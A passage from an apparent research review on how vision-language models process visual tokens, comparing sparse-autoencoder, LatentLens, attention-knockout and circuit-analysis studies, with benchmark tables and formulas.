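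The model also had to be good enough at using images for its internal states to be worth studying. These are its scores beside those of two LLaVA models with seven billion parameters, both of which had trained backbones:

| Test | CLIP with frozen Gemma | LLaVA, first version | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 920 | 832 | 1,506 |
| MME, cognition | 291 | 244 | 302 |
| LLaVA-Bench, overall | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
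| GQA | 39.6 | – | 62.0 |
| POPE, accuracy | 72.6 | 69.2 | 87.0 |

MME and GQA contain short questions about pictures, POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present, and LLaVA-Bench requires longer answers. The frozen model performs about as well as the first LLaVA and much worse than LLaVA-1.5. It was trained on far more instructions than the first LLaVA, which may have made up for its smaller backbone.

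### The case for gradual translation

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are unlike what the early layers normally process, and that the model gradually translates them into its own features. The projector's output enters at the input layer but seems to suit the middle and later layers better. This agrees with the earlier finding that the visual tokens entering GPT-J were no closer to words that fit the image than random vectors were.

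In *Too Late to Recall*, the same group (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether identifying things in later layers makes models worse at recalling facts about them. Language models retrieve facts about a named thing partly in early MLPs, at the positions of the name. If a model identifies a glacier in a photograph only in its middle layers, the early layers that would help retrieve the glacier's country have already run. The group asked 14 vision-language models about things that the models had correctly identified in pictures, and gave text-only models the names instead. Eleven of the 14 did worse from pictures than the text-only models did from names. LLaVA-MORE answered 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for its text-only backbone.

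In three LLaVA-type models, copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model into the vision-language model recovered an average of 35% of the answers that only the text-only model had got right. Copying the same outputs to random positions recovered 16%. The early layers therefore lack something useful when the input is a picture.

They also trained linear classifiers to name the pictured object from the residual stream at each layer. In the LLaVA-type models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training with images, they did well at every layer. These two models also lost little or no accuracy on the factual questions. The classifiers used the question's token positions, not the image's, so they show when the object's identity reaches the text, which may be later than when the visual tokens first contain it.

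### A model in which the visual tokens never converge

If translation in the later layers is a general property of language models, it should also appear with other backbones. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements with the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They combined each backbone with three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from images without captions.

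Both Gemma models again showed late alignment, though in the smaller Gemma with DINOv2 it appeared only near the end of the network. LLaMA-3.1-8B showed no alignment at all. Its reconstruction error and share of active features stayed high in every layer, and its match rate stayed low. One therefore cannot assume late alignment in the many vision-language models built on LLaMA.

The SAEs for LLaMA were also trained on the version without instruction training, but this is unlikely to explain the result. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested these SAEs on conversations with the instruction-trained version, and only those for the last layer did noticeably worse.

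### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then asked whether they could make visual tokens fit the text dictionary from the start. Their method, VISTA, keeps the encoder and language model frozen and adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \left\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell\!\left(e_v^{(\ell)}\right) - e_v^{(\ell)} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

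Here, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer, $e_v^{(\ell)}$ stands for the visual tokens at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the extra term applies. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because constraining more layers reduced accuracy too much. The error signal passes back through the frozen layers and SAEs and changes only the projector.

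With VISTA, visual tokens matched text tokens in reconstruction error and share of active features from the first layer, in both LLaMA and Gemma. The result for error is unsurprising because the training reduces it directly. The match rate is more informative because the added loss does not reward it, and a projector could achieve low reconstruction error with features unrelated to the picture. The match rate roughly tripled on average for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, and LLaMA reached a level similar to Gemma's. On sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs, the match rate was 0.58, compared with 0.63 for ordinary images.

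The effect on benchmark scores depended on the backbone. These are the results with DINOv2, where the first number in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for VISTA:

| Backbone | MME, perception | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | POPE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 942 / 881 | 39.2 / 41.1 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 76.6 / 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,171 / 1,086 | 41.0 / 44.2 | 47.4 / 47.3 | 83.8 / 83.2 |
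| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,015 / 1,175 | 36.6 / 42.6 | 41.0 / 51.6 | 76.6 / 84.2 |

The Gemma models' scores mostly changed little, some rising and others falling, but with CLIP, Gemma-2-9B lost 5.5 points on GQA and 6.7 on POPE. LLaMA improved on most tests with all three encoders. Scores also vary between studies, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence of any effect. For example, Kravets and colleagues' ordinary version of CLIP with Gemma-2-2B reached 81.6% on POPE, nine points more than Venhoff and colleagues reported for almost the same design.

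### Removing and replacing objects

A matching description does not prove that the language model uses the feature. To test this, Kravets and colleagues edited the visual tokens at the patches that an object covers. They subtracted the decoder direction for one concept to remove it, or added the direction for another to replace it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \beta\, v_{\text{remove}}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, v_{\text{add}}.$$

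The researchers set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 10 and applied the edits to the first three layers in Gemma and the first two in LLaMA. In one example, the model originally described a cat on a couch with a pillow. After the researchers added the "dog" direction at the cat's patches, it described a dog on a couch with a pillow. When they subtracted the "cat" direction instead, it described a person sitting on the couch.

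A larger test used 100 photographs in which the object covered 2% to 30% of the area. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description included invented details, and 2 if it worked with no invented details. The averages below are for Gemma-2-2B and two existing methods, VisionSAE and PatchSAE, which edit features inside the CLIP encoder.

| Method | Removal | Replacement |
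|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, VISTA | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA, ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| I-JEPA, VISTA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, VISTA | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| VisionSAE | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | 0.65 | 0.99 |

With DINOv2, VISTA beat the better of the existing methods by 35% on removal and 47% on replacement. About half of the removals led to invented details, so successful edits were not always clean. With LLaMA and DINOv2, VISTA raised the scores from 0.00 to 1.29 and from 0.02 to 1.56, so the method also works in the model where visual tokens had not converged.

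With CLIP, the encoder that Venhoff and colleagues used, VISTA lowered both scores for Gemma-2-2B. It raised them for the other two backbones, but they stayed far below the scores with DINOv2. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's weak results to where it stores information. Editing the cat's patches has little effect if the information about the cat is elsewhere. With Gemma-2-2B, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. With Gemma-2-9B, CLIP reached 64%, but its editing scores were still only 0.36 and 0.62, so better localisation was not enough to produce high scores.

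One weakness of the comparison with ordinary training is that the researchers used the same coefficient of 10 in both cases. A vector of length 10 changes a short visual token much more than a long one, and the added loss probably makes visual tokens shorter, since squared error is usually larger for long vectors. Some of the ordinary models' failures could therefore come from edits that were too small. Testing larger coefficients would show how much this matters.

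VISTA shows that a linear projector can be trained to express image content in features that a language model learned from text, and that the model can act on those features. It does not show that ordinary training produces such a projector, because without VISTA's extra loss, the visual tokens in the first layers did not fit the dictionary.

### What a high reconstruction error can mean

A high SAE error on visual tokens may mean that they contain something text does not, even when the language model is frozen. For example, the dictionary may have no feature for an image patch's texture or exact position. The projector can still write this information into the residual stream, which will carry it to later layers.

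The high error and many active features that Venhoff and colleagues read as misalignment could partly reflect the length of the vectors rather than any new content. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, confirmed Shukor and Cord's observation that visual tokens are longer than text tokens, and found that the gap is large. Suppose a visual token points in exactly the same direction as a text vector but is ten times as long. If the SAE reconstructs both with the same relative accuracy, the squared error of the visual token is 100 times as large. More features also become active. Ignoring biases, a feature with an input of 0.5 and a threshold of 1 is inactive on the text vector, but its input on the visual token is 5, so it becomes active.

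Gemma Scope rescales activations during training, but by one fixed number per SAE, which does not correct for individual tokens whose vectors are unusually long. Dividing the error by the variance, as the FVU does, would remove the effect of scale on the error, but not its effect on which features are active. One could remove both effects by shortening each visual token's vector to the typical length of a text vector before applying the SAE.

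Length also affects how the model processes a visual token, because an update of a given size turns a longer vector in the residual stream less. An update of length 5 at a right angle turns a vector of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only 3 degrees. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how this imbalance between visual and text tokens can hinder the combination of image and text. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of length by multiplying the projector's outputs by 0.01. The early layers then changed the visual tokens about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. The visual tokens' length seems to protect them from early layers that are of little use to them.

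This makes the idea of gradual translation less certain. Fan and colleagues also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens skipped the early layers. When the tokens entered at layer 5, the average benchmark score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The model can therefore perform about as well on these benchmarks without processing visual tokens in the early layers, at least after further training.

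A third explanation is that the SAE is being used on inputs unlike its training data. It learned which features occur together in text at one layer, and a visual token may combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. The token may also resemble text representations from a different layer, as Krojer and colleagues argue, in which case the SAE for its own layer could miss content that is there. Text-trained SAEs can still generalise to images, as He and colleagues note of those for a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

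Averaging the error over all visual tokens also hides the difference between tokens that carry information specific to the image and tokens that don't. In the models that Fan and colleagues examined, about 40% of the visual tokens contained nothing specific to the image, and removing them did not lower LLaVA-1.5's average score. If these tokens fit the text dictionary badly, they can raise the average error even though the model hardly uses them. Measuring the error separately for the two groups would show how much each contributes to the average.

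With DINOv2 and ordinary training, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 41.0% on GQA and 76.6% on POPE, close to the scores of the smaller Gemma model, whose visual tokens did eventually align. LLaMA could evidently use the image information, even though the SAEs could not describe it well. VISTA then raised the GQA score by more than ten points with the same kind of linear projector, so ordinary training had found a projector far from the best available. The failure to converge may therefore come from that projector rather than from a lasting difference between LLaMA and Gemma.

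## Comparing visual tokens with words in context

An SAE trained on text activations from one layer can show only whether a visual token resembles text at that layer. Krojer and colleagues removed this restriction with LatentLens, which requires no training and compares a visual token with words from real captions at several layers of the language model.

### How LatentLens reads a visual token

Two older methods compare a visual token with one fixed vector for each vocabulary item. EmbeddingLens, as Krojer and colleagues call it, finds the word embeddings that have the highest cosine similarity with the token. The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix instead. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that the word embeddings nearest to the visual tokens fitted the image badly at the input, while the words read off at the output were often relevant. From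 this, the researchers inferred that the language model translates visual tokens into text as they pass through its layers.

LatentLens starts by running 2.99 million captions through the language model. They come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of parts of photographs. At eight layers, spread from layer 1 to near the end, the method stores the vector at each token position, keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary item and layer. It then takes a visual token $x_i^{(\ell')}$ from any layer $\ell'$ and computes its cosine with every stored vector:

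$$s_{j,t,\ell} = \cos\!\left(x_i^{(\ell')},\; r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $t$ in caption $j$ at layer $\ell$. The five highest cosines give the description. The layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$ need not be the same, so a visual token from layer 0 can match a word from layer 8.

One of the captions is "stone tower with gold clocks". Because the language model reads from left to right, its vector for "clocks" can include information about the stone tower and the gold, and would differ from its vector for "clocks" in a caption about a bedside table. For a patch on a church tower, LatentLens can therefore return "clocks" with a phrase that suits the tower, while EmbeddingLens has only one vector for "clocks" and no phrase. In 50 cases where the word fitted the image, the researchers judged that the preceding words improved the description 64% of the time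 and were misleading 8% of the time.

The logit lens has a different weakness. It tends to return the text that would come next. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" or "potato".

Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the methods. They showed it the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that a method had returned. They left out the surrounding phrases, which tended to distract GPT-5. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was loosely related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture.

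The researchers also judged 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, which works out here at about 0.51. This is good agreement, but it shows only that GPT-5 applied the definition much as the researchers did. The definition itself is generous.

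### How many visual tokens have a fitting word

Krojer and colleagues built nine vision-language models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from pictures with captions. They trained only the projector, a three-layer network, on detailed captions averaging 167 words. They tested 100 patches from 100 images at nine layers of each model.

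LatentLens found a fitting word for 60% to 85% of the patches at nearly every layer, though the share fell to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo versions. EmbeddingLens found one for 34% to 62% of the patches with OLMo but less than 20% with Qwen2. The logit lens found one for less than 25% in the early layers of every model, and its share rose steeply in the later layers of most models.

Results varied more across six existing models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, between 55% and 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33% to 35% on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Across all 15 models and all layers, LatentLens averaged 68%, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens.

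For four of the nine controlled pairs, the researchers also tried the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction to each layer before the logit lens. The table shows the percentage of interpretable visual tokens, averaged over layers, and a 1-to-10 rating of the model's captions.

| Backbone and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
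| LLaMA3-8B, DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

With LLaMA3, DINOv2 produced more interpretable visual tokens than SigLIP, although DINOv2 was trained on images without any text. Visual tokens can therefore resemble text even if the encoder was not trained on captions. But the DINOv2 version wrote much worse captions, so a high interpretability score does not mean that the visual tokens contain precise information. On pictures of printed text, the CLIP version of OLMo yielded the exact words, while DINOv2 versions yielded generic ones such as "screenshot".

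Fan and colleagues used a much stricter test. They counted a visual token inside an object's box as a match only if the object's annotated label was among the token's five nearest word embeddings. About 2% of these tokens matched at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. The test misses synonyms, colours and parts of objects, and uses word embeddings instead of words in context, so it probably underestimates what the visual tokens contain. Still, the gap between 10% and 68% shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match.

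### What changes the score

A control with mismatched pictures would show how often the judge accepts words by chance. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) describes similar controls for LatentLens on audio models, using silence, random neighbours and shuffled labels. For images, the best substitutes are experiments in which Krojer and colleagues changed how they trained the OLMo and CLIP pair. The last column shows how many of the five nearest words, on average, the changed model shared with the original.

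| Change | Interpretable | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Backbone trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom", frozen backbone | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom", trained backbone | 42.1% | 0.0 |

A single matrix did as well as the three-layer projector, so the fit with text does not come from complex recoding in the projector. This is consistent with the earlier success of LiMBeR.

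In the last two rows, the model learned only to identify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture. Only a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", still counted as interpretable. Generic words can thus produce a score of about 40%, and may account for part of the 68% average. However, the score was about 12% after only 100 of 12,000 training steps on captions, so the judge does not accept every word.

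The scores during training also show that a visual token can resemble text at the input but not in deeper layers. After 1,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1, but only 17% were in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75%. The backbone was frozen, so the projector must have learned to produce vectors that still resembled text after the deeper layers had processed them.

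### The correction for hub neighbours

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that hub neighbours had lowered some of their scores. Hub neighbours are a few text vectors that are the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image shows. They caused the large drops in score at some layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

The separate cones for image and text vectors suggest how this can happen. In the earlier made-up example, a picture of a dog had the vector $10a + 3d$ and the word "dog" had $10b + 3d$, with a cosine of 0.08. Suppose an unrelated word has the vector $10b + 2a$. Its cosine with the picture is about 0.19, so it is a closer match than "dog". The same word would also match a picture of a cat more closely than "cat" does, because its match depends only on $a$, the part that all image vectors share.

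The correction standardises each coordinate $k$:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The researchers compute the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ from other inputs, separately for visual tokens and text. In the example, subtracting the two means removes roughly $10a$ from the picture and $10b$ from the words. This leaves $3d$ for the picture, $3d$ for "dog" and $2a$ for the unrelated word, so "dog" is now the closest match. With this correction, the three models scored roughly 50% to 80% at all layers. The scores of 33% to 35% given above are from before the correction, and the overall average of 68% appears to be as well.

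Hubs are not always errors. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows that when a language model predicts the next word, the hubs are frequent words that are often reasonable guesses. The hubs in LatentLens, however, were unrelated to the picture. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) applies LatentLens to four models and reports a similar problem. A small share of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's own method, the verbalization lens, did as well as LatentLens or better on all four models, so LatentLens does not set an upper limit on what one can read from visual tokens.

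### Early visual tokens resemble text from later layers

LatentLens records which layer each matching word comes from. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input usually match text from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, rather than layer 1. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for visual tokens at layer 0 come from layer 8. Once the visual tokens reach layer 8, they match text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, they match text from layer 16 throughout the network, and the LLaMA3 versions also match a single layer throughout. All six existing models show the leap, though in Qwen2-VL it goes only to layer 4.

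These layer numbers are approximate because the method stores text from only eight layers. A visual token that most resembled text at layer 11 would have to match layer 8 or 16.

The likely reason is that an image patch has been processed more than a word by the time it enters the language model. A word embedding is the same in every sentence, and the model's early layers add information from the words before it. For an image patch, the encoder has already added information from all the other patches. Its visual token therefore enters the language model with the kind of context that a word's vector gains only after several layers.

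How the vectors change from layer to layer fits this account. In the controlled models, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its own embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers for visual tokens. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) similarly reports that, in a model that places visual tokens in the input alongside text, text vectors changed most in the early layers and visual vectors in the later ones.

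Fan and colleagues tested performance by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens skip early layers. Entry at layer 5 did no harm, but entry at layer 8 lowered the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 51.9, and entry at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. The best entry point was therefore earlier than layers 8 to 16, so visual tokens can resemble the text at a layer without being ready to enter there.

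Hub neighbours could also affect the layer matches. If a model's hubs come mainly from one layer, visual tokens will seem to match that layer throughout the network. Krojer and colleagues looked for a related problem, a few extreme coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, and found no systematic evidence of it. But they give corrected interpretability scores for only three models and no corrected layer matches, so the constant layer matches in LLaMA3 and Qwen2 are less certain than the general leap.

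### How much of delayed alignment this explains

Venhoff and colleagues found that visual tokens in Gemma-2-2B fit the text SAEs only from about layer 18 of 26. Each SAE had learned only from text at its own layer, so visual tokens in earlier layers could fit poorly and still resemble text from other layers. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that visual tokens resemble text from the start.

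Suppose a visual token at layer 2 resembles text vectors from layer 12. The layer 2 SAE was not trained on such vectors, so it uses many features and still reconstructs the token poorly. If the token changes little between layers 2 and 12, the layer 12 SAE can reconstruct it well. The error falls because the text vectors have come to resemble the token.

This can explain why visual tokens fit the early SAEs badly and the later ones well. It also weakens the idea of gradual translation, since the error could fall without the language model turning an unreadable vector into a readable one. Applying SAEs from the middle layers to early visual tokens in the same Gemma model would test the explanation. Krojer and colleagues did not study Gemma-2, and the depths do not match exactly. Layer 18 of 26 is about 70% of the way through the network, while layers 8 and 16 of a 32-layer model are at 25%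 and 50%.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) found some agreement between text and images even within the same early layer. The researchers took the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" from a layer of Gemma 3 and adjusted the pixels of an image until its representation at that layer aligned with the vector. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of the intended animals, activities or seasons. A mismatch between layers therefore cannot be the full explanation in Gemma 3. However, the experiment shows only that an image can be made to match a text vector, and ordinary photographs may not match in the same way. Gemma 3 also had much more training with images than the small models with frozen backbones.

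This explanation does not account for the LLaMA result. Kravets and colleagues found that the text SAE did not fit visual tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B at any layer. If the visual tokens had resembled text from the same middle layer at every depth, as LatentLens suggests for LLaMA3-8B, the SAE for that middle layer should have fitted them well.

Vector length may account for part of this, because it affects the SAE measures but not a cosine. Krojer and colleagues found that the longest visual tokens in LLaMA3 and Qwen2 had coordinates about 100 times as large as those in OLMo. In LLaMA3, these appeared at the input, so they could raise the SAE error from the first layer on. Length could also lower the match rate, because Kravets and colleagues used the three strongest feature activations in the whole image. A few very long visual tokens with little content could supply all three, while LatentLens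 samples patches at random and weights them equally.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the gain in accuracy from VISTA showed that LLaMA's ordinary projector had a shortcoming. The two LLaMA studies also used different model versions, projectors and training data, any of which could contribute.

### Whose text vectors, and what a match can show

When the backbone is frozen, a close match shows that visual tokens resemble something the model learned from text. Qwen2-VL's developers also trained its backbone on images. For this model, Krojer and colleagues took the text vectors from the tuned backbone, not from the original Qwen2.

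This is a sensible way to interpret the tuned model, but it cannot show whether the features existed before tuning. Training could have moved the text and image vectors towards each other, or created a new direction that both now use, and LatentLens would still find a close match. One could test for this by encoding the same captions with the base model and comparing the visual tokens with both sets of vectors. A poor match with the base model would be ambiguous, though, because the whole space might have rotated during training. The same uncertainty applies to the OLMo version with a trained backbone, whose score rose by 5.5 points, because the researchers do not specify which backbone supplied its text vectors.

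The captions limit what LatentLens can return. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of the matching words, which may partly reflect Visual Genome's focus on objects. Scientific images and cultural settings that are rare in the captions may get poor descriptions. The number of stored vectors matters less. Keeping only a random 1% of them lowered the average score on three models from 72% to 67%.

The nearest caption's wording is less stable than its score. In one experiment, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the nearest captions for 20 visual tokens, and the researchers kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity. They found a closer match for 17 of the 20 tokens. For instance, "the placard shows assorted meats" replaced "The sign reads dried beef king". The nearest caption is therefore only the best available approximation of a visual token's content.

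A close match also does not show that the language model uses that content. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether the words they find influence the output. They tried setting some of the interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to zero to see which mattered more for captions, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish.

A stronger test is to push a visual token towards a different word and see whether the answer changes. Kravets and colleagues did this with SAE directions, and with DINOv2 the edits mostly failed unless VISTA had shaped the projector. The model may still use the text-like content despite that failure. The researchers edited the first two or three layers, and if they used directions from those layers' own SAEs, the directions may not have suited visual tokens that resembled text from much later in the network.

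## Where image and text information meet inside the model

In LLaVA-style models, the causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to a question that follows them, so the model can combine information from the image and the question only at text positions. The mask doesn't determine which layers do this, which visual tokens matter, or whether the model then processes image content with the same components it uses for text.

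### Blocking attention to find the route

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, cut chosen attention connections while a model ran and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. This technique, attention knockout, works by changing the causal mask. Let $T$ be a set of positions that should lose access to another set, $S$. In the affected layers, the mask becomes

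$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & j > i \ \text{ or } \ (i \in T \text{ and } j \in S) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The effect of the block is the percentage change in the answer's probability, $100\,(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability without the block and $p_2$ is the probability with it. The researchers applied the block to a window of nine layers at a time and moved the window through the network.

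The main model tested was LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The tests used six types of question from GQA, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and included only questions that the model answered correctly.

The model predicts its answer from the last position of the prompt. Blocking attention from that position to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on one question type. Blocking its attention to the image had little effect on most question types, so the image content must have reached it mainly through the question positions.

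Blocking the question positions from the image lowered the probability in two separate groups of layers. The drop averaged about 60% at layers 0 to 4. Near layer 10, it was about 21% for four of the question types and smaller for the two that involved comparison or logic. Most of the first drop came from blocking visual tokens outside the boxes around the relevant objects, and most of the second from blocking those inside. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question positions first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects.

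The evidence that there are two stages is stronger than the evidence for what each one transfers. More visual tokens usually lie outside the boxes than inside, so blocking the outside tokens also removes more connections. The timing of the stages is approximate, because a window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8 and one centred on layer 10 starts at layer 6. Narrower windows also produced two drops, but the first was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a LLaVA model built on LLaMA-3, the two stages were visible only after the researchers separated the object tokens from the rest.

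*FlowMM* (2025) reports that in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens attend mainly to other image tokens, and text tokens to other text tokens. This need not contradict the knockout results, because a connection with a small attention weight can still carry information that the answer depends on.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last position. The probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, and later layers capitalized the first letter. By then, the model has little need for the visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.6-13B, removing them from the last 20 layers cut the running time by about 40% without reducing accuracy.

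### Which visual tokens carry an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024) tried to locate the information about an object by replacing some of the projector's outputs with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 pictures. They used 4,318 photographs, each containing one small target object that the model could identify normally but not when noise covered it. This rules out most guessing from the surroundings.

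The researchers either asked for a description or asked whether the object was present. For a separate set of 100 images, they asked a specific question, such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
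| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Most important by a gradient score | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the information about the object lies in the tokens at its location or right beside it. It probably spreads to neighbouring tokens inside the image encoder. Replacing the tokens that have unusually long vectors, which some researchers believe store a summary of the whole picture, made almost no difference. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on object tokens in three models, stronger for locating an object than for naming it.

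These results seem to conflict with those of Kravets and colleagues, who found that with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature was usually outside the object's bounding box. Both results can be true if a token far from the object has the highest activation but most of the information the model uses stays near the object. LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP, but its language model is different, and Kravets and colleagues found far better localisation with a larger Gemma.

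Neo and colleagues also used attention knockout but, unlike Zhang and colleagues, found that the last position takes some object information directly from the image. When they stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, performance fell to 82% of normal, and when they did so in every layer, it fell to 67%.

The questions may explain the difference. Several of Zhang and colleagues' question types name the possible answers, so the model can collect evidence for each option at the positions of words such as "wood" and "metal". An open question such as "What is on the bed?" doesn't name the object it asks about. Neo and colleagues also began the model's answer with "It is a", so the model had to produce a noun at the last position. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the only question type with some direct flow from the image was also open.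 But the model kept two thirds of its performance on that type when this flow was blocked in every layer, so much of the information must have taken other routes.

Neo and colleagues found no sign of one proposed route, in which the last row of visual tokens gathers a summary of the picture. Cutting that row off from all the earlier visual tokens did not affect the answers.

They also used the logit lens to look for object names in the visual tokens. In 170 photographs with large objects, 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the correct class name at the best layer, on average layer 26 of 33. Most of the transfer from image to text happens in earlier layers, so it cannot depend on the visual tokens first reaching a form that the logit lens decodes as the object's name.

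### Separate circuits for the same task

Knockout experiments show where information travels but not which components process it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the components that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for image and text versions of the same five tasks. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, giving the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model received either a picture of objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", and had to say how many there were of one kind.

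A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Here, the components were attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions. To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. They then estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if one component took its activation from the other prompt. They used gradients to estimate this for all components at once, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for their neuron scores.

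To test a circuit, the researchers kept its components as they were and gave every other component its activation from the other prompt. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the other answer. The circuit's faithfulness is then

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}},$$

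where "full" is the intact model and "none" is the model with every component replaced. The researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks.

They measured overlap with the same ratio that Shukor and Cord used for weights, called intersection over union (IoU), and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}.$$

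The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. These overlaps are much lower than the one of about 0.65 that Shukor and Cord found between the weights used for image questions and those used for plain text. But they kept at least half of all weights, while a circuit contains only the few components that most affect a particular answer.

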